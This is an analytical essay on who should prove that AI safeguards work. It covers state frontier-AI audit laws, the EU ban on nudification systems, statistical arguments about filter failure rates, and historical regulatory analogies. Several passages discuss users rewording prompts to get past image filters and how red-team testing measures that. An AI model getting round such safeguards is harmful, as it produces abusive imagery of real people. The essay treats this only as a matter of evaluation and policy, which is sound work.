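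The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds one. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes operate as intended.

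Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests more than the law requires. If a framework promises that outside experts will test a filter before each release, the auditor can check that the tests took place and that the developer acted on them as promised, but doesn't have to try to break the filter. If the framework set no minimum amount of testing, the developer could pass even if the experts spent only one afternoon on it.

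The section also bans false or misleading statements, so an ambitious auditor could reasonably go further and compare the developer's public claims about a safeguard with its internal test results. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the published documents and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. If a company had announced that its filter was highly effective after a test in which half the attacks succeeded, this kind of audit should expose the discrepancy.

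### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that the ban also covers video and audio. The deal that legislators reached in May prohibits putting a system on the EU market to make such content, or using one to do so. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the deal also prohibits putting a system on the market without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent such use. This last prohibition can apply to an ordinary image generator whose provider never intended it to make such content.

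The provider of such a generator must therefore have safeguards, whether or not it has published a plan. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists filtering, refusal training, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, moderation of prompts, and review of finished content. A provider could adopt all of these, and its system could still produce the banned images whenever a user rewords the request.

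Whether that provider has complied depends on what "reasonable" means. The measures have to be there "to prevent such creation", and a filter that ordinary users can easily avoid prevents very little, though the provider might argue that it is reasonable because competitors use the same one. A single banned image can't be enough to prove a breach, or the word "reasonable" would mean nothing. An authority needs to know how often the safeguards fail, for which users, and whether the provider could have fixed the failures at a tolerable cost.

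Euronews (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, that national authorities can withdraw unsafe products, and that providers "must prove" their systems meet the standards. None of the three prohibitions listed by the Law Society of Ireland and EUbusiness requires providers to submit test results before launch. In practice, a provider will probably have to produce its evidence when an authority starts asking questions, so it would be wise to prepare that evidence beforehand.

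### The duties compared

The table sets out what each rule asks about safeguards.

| Rule | Have safeguards | Describe them | Follow a published or filed plan | Show that they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges (2023) | Yes, for some risks, but voluntary | Mostly no | No | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Yes, where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, by criteria that the company sets and justifies |
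| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework promises | Yes, publicly | Yes | No, but the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Whatever the framework promises | Yes, publicly and "in detail" | Yes | No, but the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| Illinois's SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Whatever the framework promises | Yes, publicly | Yes, and an auditor checks | No, though the auditor may find misleading claims |
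| EU nudification ban | Yes, "reasonable" ones | No | No | Probably, if an authority investigates |

A company could give the same document to several of these regulators, but they would have to assess it differently. A system card, the report that developers publish with a new model, may satisfy California's disclosure duty by containing the required summaries, while the AI Office would have to decide whether the results in it justify releasing the model.

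### How to argue that a safeguard is adequate

When a rule does require evidence that a safeguard works, the developer needs an argument that connects its test results to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. The argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions linking the two, and the findings that would overturn the claim. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse that follow a similar order. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why all this is sufficient.

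Suppose a company that runs a photo-editing app has to show that its measures against nudification are reasonable. "Our safeguards prevent misuse" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, in normal use, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get a sexual image from an uploaded photo of a real person succeed.

The company's two safeguards are a prompt filter that misses 5% of abusive requests and a classifier that misses 2% of banned images. Multiplying these rates gives the 0.1% the company claims, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If the unusual requests that get past the filter also tend to produce images that confuse the classifier, the combined rate could be as high as 2%, or 20 times what the company claims, so the company has to test the whole system.

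If testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Testers often cannot run this kind of test for child sexual abuse material, because in many countries making such an image is a crime even for them. The company must then rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the classifier recognises related but lawful images.

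Even 3,000 failed attempts support the claim only on certain assumptions:

- The testers tried as hard, and in as many ways, as real users will.
- The company tested the version that it now sells, with the same settings.
- Users can't switch off the filter or run the model without it.

An authority should check how the safeguard was tested and whether the model's parameters are public before it looks at the success rate. If the company's staff wrote all 3,000 test prompts in English in a week, the result is weak evidence about users who write in other languages or share tricks with one another. The result is nearly irrelevant if the model's parameters are public.

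The authority also has to decide whether a failure rate of one in 1,000 is low enough. If users make a million abusive attempts a year, 1,000 will succeed at that rate. A user who tries 200 times has about an 18% chance of getting at least one image, if the attempts are independent. The company could reduce this risk by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, an important safeguard that the failure rate for single attempts doesn't reflect. That rate also doesn't include false alarms, such as refusing to edit a medical photograph, which affect what is reasonable.

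Finally, the company should state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a public method that succeeds more than once in 1,000 attempts, a new version of the model, or a rise in complaints from victims. Otherwise, it can dismiss each failure as an isolated case.

Developers of frontier models must make the same kind of argument with less direct evidence. Nobody can ethically test a safeguard against biological weapons by letting people try to build such weapons. Testers instead measure whether the model answers dangerous questions or helps with harmless tasks that need similar skills. The argument therefore also assumes that success on these substitute tests predicts success in causing harm, which testing the safeguard cannot confirm.

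A developer can allow for this uncertainty by demanding more from the safeguard than the estimated risk requires. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example that the evaluator METR published based on the EU code, compares the effectiveness of safeguards with the measured risk and adds safety margins that depend on how uncertain the estimates are. If the developer of the photo app could accept one success in 200 attempts, evidence for one in 1,000 would leave a fivefold margin. For a biological weapon, a developer knows neither number that well and may struggle to justify any particular margin.

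The developer could instead argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards. The strength of the filter then matters much less, but the developer has to make the argument again for each more capable model. The state laws also give the developer an incentive to leave both arguments out of its framework, since an auditor or attorney general can hold it to whatever it writes there. A legislature that wants to see these arguments has to require them explicitly.

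## What happened when other regulators relied on unproven techniques?

Regulators in other fields have accepted techniques before anyone had shown they worked in practice, with mixed results. A US checklist for removing identities from health records has held up fairly well in tests. A drug that regulators approved on an indirect measure of benefit stayed on the market for four years after a large trial found no benefit. For carbon capture at power plants and the scanning of private messages, regulators are still arguing over what would count as proof.

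### Health records without names

American hospitals and insurers can share health records freely once the records no longer identify anyone. In 2000, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule offers two ways to de-identify records, which HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* calls Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, exact dates and, in most areas, all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical training finds that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents why.

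The list was a response to a known attack. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees that omitted names but included ZIP code, date of birth and sex. She bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge, which gave the same three details next to each name, and found the record of the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney later estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

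A rough calculation shows why ZIP code, sex and birth date can identify people, and why the Safe Harbor checklist helps. An average five-digit ZIP code has about 10,000 residents. There are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date (2 × 80 years × 365 days), so if people were spread evenly across them, about 84% of residents would have a combination to themselves. Safe Harbor shortens the ZIP code to three digits, which covers around 370,000 residents, and the birth date to the year. That leaves 160 combinations of sex and birth year, each shared by an average of more than 2,000 people.

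Most of the famous attacks used data that would have failed the HIPAA standard. In 2013, for example, Sweeney matched 35 of 81 newspaper reports of accidents and illnesses to hospital records that Washington State sold for $50, but those records included full ZIP codes and the patient's age in months. In 2011, Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 re-identification attacks and found only one on health data that met an existing standard. In that test, Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky compared about 15,000 Safe Harbor records with commercial data on named people. They found 28 apparent matches, but only 2 were correct, or about one for every 7,500 records. An attacker without the hospital's own list of names could not have told which 2 were correct.

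The low rate depends on what else the records contain. Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep diagnoses and researchers keep details such as occupation or type of house. In 2017 Sweeney and colleagues tested data from a study of pollution in homes in two small Californian communities, and correctly named about a quarter of the participants even though the data met Safe Harbor. The pollution study was very small and its location was public, which made the attack much easier, but a checklist like Safe Harbor can't take such circumstances into account.

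An expert can, which is the main argument for the second route. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the expert considers how easily someone could link the data to a source that names people, applies protective methods, and then tests whether the expected recipients could still identify anyone. The weakness is that the hospital chooses the expert, and HHS does not license experts. Hunton Privacy Blog's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* (2012) reports that HHS also declined to set a numerical level for "very small" risk. It adds that a determination has no expiry date, though it may need re-examination as technology and available information change. Two experts could therefore approve very different levels of risk, and an approval from ten years ago may still be in use.

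HHS has been slow to revisit its de-identification rule. It held a workshop on the rule's two methods in March 2010 and published guidance in November 2012. Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI* notes that the guidance clarified the rule without changing it. The list of 18 identifiers is still essentially the one from the early 2000s. This has done less harm than it could have, because the drafters started from a measurable property, how many people share a combination of details, and drew on Census Bureau research into it.

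In AI, the comparison with health records works best for training data. A developer could strip identifiers from a set of medical notes before training on them, then measure how many people's records are still unique. The comparison works poorly for a finished model. A hospital still has the patients' names, so it can check whether each attempt at re-identification is right, but nobody has a record of what a large model retains about a particular person. AI may also make the low re-identification rates found for health records less reassuring. The best-known low rate is from 2011, and a language model can now search news stories and social media for matches with far less effort than Kwok and Lafky could.

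### Deleted files on flash drives

When a computer overwrites a file on a magnetic hard disk, the new data physically replace the old. Advice on disposing of computers relied on this for years. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, published SP 800-88, its guidelines on removing data from storage media. SP 800-88 concluded that a single overwrite could clear most media of the day. The guidelines gained legal weight in 2009, when HHS told hospitals that they did not have to report a breach of health data if they had cleared or destroyed the storage in line with SP 800-88.

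Phones, memory sticks and solid-state drives use flash chips, which can't replace a piece of data in place. A flash chip has to erase a large block at once, which is slow and wears out the chip, so the drive's controller writes the new version somewhere else and updates an internal index. The computer can then access only the new version, but the old one stays on the chip until the controller reuses the block. Drives also contain more memory than their advertised capacity, and an overwriting program can't address the extra part.

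In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested whether methods for erasing hard disks worked on flash drives (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). They filled drives with recognisable patterns, ran each method, and read the chips directly, bypassing the controller. Every method for overwriting a single file failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file's contents on the solid-state drives. Overwriting the whole drive twice usually worked, but on one drive about 1% of the data survived twenty passes.

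The drives' own erase commands did better when manufacturers had implemented them properly. Eight of the twelve drives tested reported support for the standard command. One encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check it, and only four of the other seven erased reliably. One drive reported success but left all its data intact. A company that kept that drive's confirmation as proof of deletion would have been honestly mistaken, much like an engineer who relies on a bad test to swear that a model has forgotten something. In a talk later that year, *Issues and Trends in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei (2011) warned of a "false sense of security".

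NIST took almost four years to respond with a full revision. The December 2014 edition covered flash in more detail, warned that overwriting might not reach every part of a drive, and recommended stronger commands or destruction for sensitive data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced that edition in September 2025, almost eleven years later. It concentrates on how an organisation should run and check its sanitisation programme. For methods that suit particular devices, it refers readers to technical standards, which can change without a new edition of the guidelines.

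The new edition's definition of success is also worth copying. According to NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, an announcement of the revision, sanitisation makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A company that uses this definition has to decide whom it is protecting the data from. The data on an overwritten memory stick may be safe from someone who finds it on a train but not from a laboratory that can read its chips.

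This closely resembles machine unlearning. In both cases, the ordinary interface stops showing the data while the underlying medium still contains them, so a check through that interface passes. One remedy for flash, cryptographic erasure, also resembles SISA, the sharding method for exact unlearning, because the owner must prepare for deletion before storing anything. The drive encrypts everything from the start, and deleting the key makes the data unreadable.

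But Wei and colleagues could settle the question by opening the drives and looking for the pattern they had written. A model's parameters contain no such pattern, so a comparable test needs a second model trained without the data. Companies that doubted the software could also shred a drive for a few dollars, while the developer of a large language model has no alternative that is both cheap and certain.

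### Clean cars in 1975

US air pollution law has dealt with unproven technology more openly than most laws have. In 1970 Congress required 1975 model cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, although no manufacturer could yet build such a car. Congress therefore let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if a manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them and had shown that effective technology was not available, and if a study by the National Academy of Sciences didn't contradict this.

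In 1972 the manufacturers applied for the suspension, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. No car had yet met the standards over the required 50,000 miles of driving, and the Academy had concluded that the technology was not available in time. Ruckelshaus relied instead on his staff's prediction that some cars would pass. The staff had taken test results from cars with catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust, and adjusted them for differences such as cleaner fuel and wear on the catalyst.

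The manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington decided *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The court divided the burden of proof into steps. The manufacturers first had to show that the technology was not available, which they did with their own test failures and the Academy's report. The EPA could still disagree based on a prediction, but only if it showed that its prediction method was reliable. The court found that the EPA had not shown this, because several of the adjustments rested on assumptions the agency had not supported.

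The court also compared the two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly granted the suspension, somewhat dirtier cars would be on sale for one more year. If it wrongly refused, a large manufacturer might be unable to sell cars at all, with serious consequences for jobs. That difference gave the court a reason to demand better evidence from the EPA. The comparison might have favored refusal if the suspension had been longer or the pollutant deadlier.

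Two months later Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim standards, and most manufacturers met them by fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 cars. After further delays by the EPA and Congress, the full hydrocarbon standard took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard in 1981. The technology did work, but roughly five years later than Congress had demanded. It's hard to know whether manufacturers would have developed it as quickly under a weaker law, but they had done little about emissions before they faced a deadline.

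Regulators could measure progress throughout because everyone used the same driving test and counted grams of pollutant per mile. Watermarking has no such test. Exhaust gases also can't evade a test, although a manufacturer can program a car to cheat, as Volkswagen later did. The court had to decide whether an industry could build something in time, while the usual question about an AI safeguard is whether a product already on sale does what the company claims.

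### Carbon capture and "adequately demonstrated"

For power plants, unlike cars, section 111 of the Clean Air Act has the EPA set an emission limit that plants could achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that the agency determines has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Plants can meet the limit by other means, so the evidence about a technology determines how strict the limit is even for plants that never use it. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, a provider is excused from doing more if the technology is weak, but nobody converts the state of the art into a numerical limit.

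Courts have never required the EPA to wait until a technology is in routine use. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus*, also from 1973, the same appeals court allowed the agency to consider what it could fairly project for the future, as long as it did more than speculate. Disputes under section 111 therefore often concern how far the EPA may project beyond existing plants.

In April 2024 the EPA based a major rule on carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust for storage underground. According to EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024), coal plants whose owners planned to run them long term, and new gas plants that run most of the time, would have to control 90% of their carbon pollution by the early 2030s. The EPA's evidence included a coal unit in Saskatchewan with equipment designed to capture 90%, and a project in Texas that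 had captured about that share of the gas it treated. Critics replied that the Saskatchewan unit's average over the years was well below 90%, and that the Texas project had treated only part of one unit's exhaust. The EPA attributed the shortfalls to fixable faults and operating choices.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, EPA denied requests to reconsider the rule. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that the standards "remain in place and undisturbed". Five months later, under a new administration, EPA (2025) proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing mainly that their emissions do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. As an alternative, it proposed a narrower repeal that would still remove the standards based on carbon capture.

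In comments on that proposal, the Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing with other states, argued that carbon capture "has not been adequately demonstrated yet" and costs too much. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), replied that the EPA had been right in 2024 to find 90% capture adequately demonstrated, and that the proposal unlawfully introduced a new standard for demonstration. Both sides were arguing about the same few plants, and disagreed mostly about whether a plant must already have sustained 90% capture at full scale or whether the EPA may infer that the next one will.

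On 14 September 2026 the agency adopted a partial repeal close to the narrower alternative. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a report to Congress by the US government's auditor, attributes the repeal to "a reevaluation of the best system of emission reduction" and gives its effective date as 16 November 2026. In a fact sheet on the decision, EPA (2026) says the technology is not available "at the scale and pace required". The agency has also proposed to repeal the remaining limits, this time arguing that Congress never authorized it to set them.

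Health and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*), and twenty-one states followed on 1 October. The states argue that the EPA failed to consider reasonable alternatives properly (Daly and McDermott, 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* had already suggested one, asking why the agency did not lower the requirement to 80% or 75% if it doubted 90%. As of 3 November, the court had not ruled on the merits (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). No court had decided whether the 2024 finding was sound either, because the judges had paused the earlier lawsuits when the administration changed.

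The NRDC's question is a good one in principle, since evidence that a technology falls short of 90% may still support a lower figure. The answer depends partly on cost, because a plant needs much of the same expensive equipment to capture 75%. The case also shows a weakness in letting the agency that writes the rule decide whether the technology is ready, since the EPA reached opposite conclusions within two and a half years with little new operating experience. SEJ's *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) notes that the litigation will probably lead the administration to attack a technology it has at other times promoted. In 1973, the Academy's report on car emissions gave the court an assessment that neither the EPA nor the manufacturers had written, but Section 111 doesn't require one.

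An AI regulator could face the same kind of reversal if its rule depends on finding a safeguard "mature". The timescales differ, though. A capture plant takes years to build, so operators need to know the rule long in advance and evidence accumulates slowly. A company can install a new watermark in weeks, and an attacker can publish a way to remove it just as quickly.

### Makena and the indirect measure

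The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, a company may instead show that the drug affects a measure reasonably likely to predict that benefit, such as tumour size. The company must usually then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself.

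Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 on the basis of one trial with 463 women. Of those who received the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. Parents and doctors cared about whether the baby survived in good health, but the timing of birth was only an indirect measure of that, and the trial was too small to show whether the drug improved babies' survival or health. In 2006 most of the FDA's outside advisers had doubted that birth before 37 weeks was an adequate substitute, but the agency accepted it after new research linked even slightly early birth to worse health.

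The placebo group's rate of 55% was also high, even for women with this history. The group may have been unlucky or at special risk, which would have made the drug look better.

The confirmatory trial included about 1,700 women, and its results came out in March 2019. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and about 5% of babies in each group died or had serious complications. The drug had therefore failed on both the indirect measure, early birth, and the benefit to babies which that measure was supposed to predict. The manufacturer argued that most participants lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk than the American women in the first trial. The FDA's staff looked for a group of higher-risk women who had benefited and found no convincing evidence of one.

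Approval had made the evidence harder to get. Once doctors in the United States could prescribe the drug and professional bodies recommended it, few women there wanted to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad. The trial took nine years, and the manufacturer could then dispute the result on the grounds that most participants were outside the United States.

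Withdrawal was also slow. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial's results and twelve years after the approval.

Congress had changed the law a few months earlier, in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug through a shorter procedure, without the full hearing that Makena's manufacturer received. The power to require an earlier trial would not have helped with Makena, because its confirmatory trial began in 2009, before the approval. The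 shorter withdrawal procedure might have saved two years or more.

Many AI safety claims also rest on indirect measures. An unlearning benchmark is used to predict whether a model will reveal something to real users, and a refusal rate is used to predict whether people will cause harm. Makena shows that a plausible link between an indirect measure and the real outcome can fail even when the measure comes from a randomised trial, which is better evidence than most AI safeguards have. A trial after release could also have Makena's recruitment problem, because if a regulator orders every provider to use a filter, researchers lose the unfiltered services they need for comparison.

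Drug regulation differs from AI regulation in two large ways. Bodies don't change their behaviour to defeat a drug, so a good trial remains informative for decades, whereas a test of a watermark can become obsolete when someone publishes a new tool for defeating it. The FDA also decides whether a drug can be sold. It could attach conditions to Makena's approval and eventually remove the drug from the market, while most of the AI laws discussed so far give the regulator no decision to make before release. After release, nobody can withdraw a model whose parameters are already on thousands of computers.

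### Scanning private messages in the UK

Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, takes a more cautious approach to an unproven technique, at least on paper. Section 121 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order a service to do its best to develop or obtain such technology. Before issuing either order, Ofcom must consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking into account its effects on privacy and free expression.

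End-to-end encryption, used by services such as WhatsApp and Signal, prevents the service from scanning messages because only the sender and recipient can read them. The main proposed alternative is to scan on the user's phone before encryption, by converting each picture into a short fingerprint and comparing it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple announced such a system in 2021. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as other images, and critics warned that governments could add other material to the list of fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

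Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, as the bill neared the end of its passage, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where technically feasible and where the technology had been accredited as accurate enough. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat. The government replied that its policy had not changed, and the power stayed in the bill.

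The accreditation condition is legally stronger than the feasibility condition. The Act itself requires the technology to be accredited by Ofcom, or someone it appoints, against minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves on Ofcom's advice. The promise about feasibility comes from the minister's statement, so a later government could take a different view of what is feasible without amending the section. A court would probably still ask whether an order that nobody could carry out was proportionate.

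In December 2024 Ofcom began consulting on the standards and on how it would use the power. It asked whether accreditation should require only an audit of the developer's evidence or also independent tests of the technology's performance. Performance tests would be far more informative, but they need large collections of illegal images that few organisations may lawfully hold. The consultation closed in March 2025. At the end of that year, more than two years after the Act became law, the government had not approved any standards, so Ofcom had no accredited technology to require.

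Accuracy standards will have to be extremely strict because abuse images are a tiny share of what people send. Suppose a service carries 100 million pictures a day, of which 100 show abuse, and the scanner catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 90 abuse images and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. Matching against known images can have a far lower false positive rate. A classifier for new abuse images would struggle to get the rate that low because it has to judge what a picture shows.

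Section 121 has so far avoided the error of the flash drive guidelines, because no service can claim to have met a notice with an untested technique. But it has not protected any child either, and services have little reason to invest in technology that they might then have to use to scan their users. The Act's second power, to order a service to develop technology, could change that, but such an order would raise the same privacy objections.

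The comparison with watermarks is limited because a failed scanner does more harm. A watermark that nobody can detect is mostly useless, but a faulty scanner exposes innocent people's private pictures to strangers and perhaps to the police. Even a scanner that works perfectly examines everyone's messages. Accreditation in advance is therefore easier to justify for scanning than for watermarking.

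### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

The table shows how long each regulator took to act once there was serious evidence of a problem.

| Case | Evidence of a problem | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Sweeney's attack, 1997 | HIPAA privacy rule, December 2000 | About 3 years |
| Flash storage | Wei and colleagues, February 2011 | Revised guidelines, December 2014 | 3 years and 10 months |
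| Car emissions | Court ruling, February 1973 | One-year suspension, April 1973 | 2 months |
| Makena | Confirmatory trial, March 2019 | Withdrawal, April 2023 | 4 years and 1 month |

The table omits carbon capture because the EPA's reversal followed an election rather than a decisive new test. It also omits message scanning because Ofcom has not yet relied on it.

The quickest response came where Congress had written the suspension, its length and its conditions into the original law. The FDA had equally clear evidence about Makena, but its procedure let the manufacturer contest the withdrawal for years. This suggests that a regulator's speed depends at least as much on the powers it already has as on the strength of the evidence.

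The worst results came when regulators relied on evidence about a related question instead of the one they had to answer. NIST's early advice drew on experience with magnetic disks, and the FDA relied on the timing of births. HIPAA's drafters did better by starting from what they wanted to prevent, a person standing out in the data. But health records may also have escaped serious harm because few people have tried to re-identify them, or because those who succeeded kept quiet. The published tests can't rule out either explanation.

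Six cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The cases are well known partly because something went wrong or people fought over them, and a regulator's quiet successes with unproven techniques are rarely studied this much. None of the techniques that clearly failed did so because an opponent kept adapting to it. Flash drives and Makena would have failed even if nobody had tried to defeat them, so evidence about a watermark or a filter can probably go out of date faster than their histories suggest.

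## Who should have to prove that a technique works, and with how much evidence?

The company that relies on a safety technique should usually have to prove that it works, because the company has the system and the data and earns the profits. But when a failure would do serious harm, an independent laboratory should choose or run the tests. The amount of evidence needed depends on the error rate the company claims, how often the thing it wants to detect occurs, and whether anyone will try to defeat the technique.

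### Four possible bearers

Someone has to pay for the tests, and someone has to lose if the results are unclear. The same party need not do both.

The developer knows how its technique works and where it is weak, and can test it before release. The developer also profits from the product, so it can treat testing as a business expense and reduce that expense by claiming less. The obvious objection to making the developer prove that its technique works is that it will choose tests it expects to pass.

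A regulator has no product to sell, and it could put every company's technique through the same test, which is necessary for applying a comparative duty such as Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. But taxpayers would pay for the testing, and the regulator would have to ask each company for access. If the regulator also had to prove that a technique fails, a company could protect itself by making its system hard to test.

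An accredited laboratory has specialist staff and can spread the cost of its equipment over many clients. But it may be less independent when those clients choose and pay it, because they may prefer a lenient laboratory.

The person harmed by a failure has the strongest motive to expose it but is usually the least able to do so. Someone who asks a company to erase her forum posts can't see its training records, and a student flagged for cheating by a detector rarely knows the detector's error rate. These people can usefully trigger an investigation, but if the law requires them to prove the fault, most faults will stay unproven.

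The burden of proof can also shift during a dispute, as it did between the car manufacturers and the EPA in *International Harvester*. A developer might first have to produce sound test results. A challenger would then need to show a specific flaw, such as a working attack.

### A reasonable basis before the claim

US advertising law places the burden on the company from the start. In a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC reaffirmed that a company needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC may then decide not to sue.

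How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about safety features, which must have scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. A claim that a chatbot's filter protects children would plausibly fall under that standard.

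In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for recognising AI-generated text from its style. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, including on text from ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The advertised figure came from the students' result of 98.3% on academic text. On other text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-generated passages.

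The students had published all these results, so Workado did have evidence. But the figure it advertised was for academic abstracts, while most of its customers were checking marketing copy and other plain prose.

*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the FTC described 53% as the tool's accuracy when it announced the case, and that one of its directors said the tool did "no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is a detection rate. If it comes from the same evenly mixed test as the 74.5% accuracy, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, though a 4% error rate is still far too high for accusing students.

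Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order unanimously. The order bars the company from advertising how well any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep records that include its test data and methods, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected use, and any results that contradict its claims. A regulator could ask for the same records from any company that reports a detection rate.

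Outsiders may never see that file. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement to post a summary of the evidence online, but that requirement is missing from both the order's text and the FTC's summary of the final version.

The FTC still pursues such cases, and in August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). But the reasonable-basis rule applies only to companies that make claims to customers, so a company that advertises nothing about its watermark has nothing to substantiate. A legislature could close this gap by requiring companies to state a detection rate and a false positive rate, and then applying the rule to those statements.

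### How many texts does a test need?

Suppose a company claims that its detector has a false positive rate below 1%. It runs the detector on n unmarked texts and gets no false alarms. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

The company therefore needs 299 texts without an error. For a claim of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Dividing three by the claimed rate gives an approximate answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

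If the detector does make errors in 299 texts, the result may depend on who carries the burden of proof.

| False positives in 299 texts | What the test shows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The true rate is below 1% |
| 1 to 6 | Neither side has proved its case |
| 7 or more | The true rate is above 1% |

With three false positives, a developer can't prove that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and a regulator can't prove that it is above 1%. A small test therefore favours whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof.

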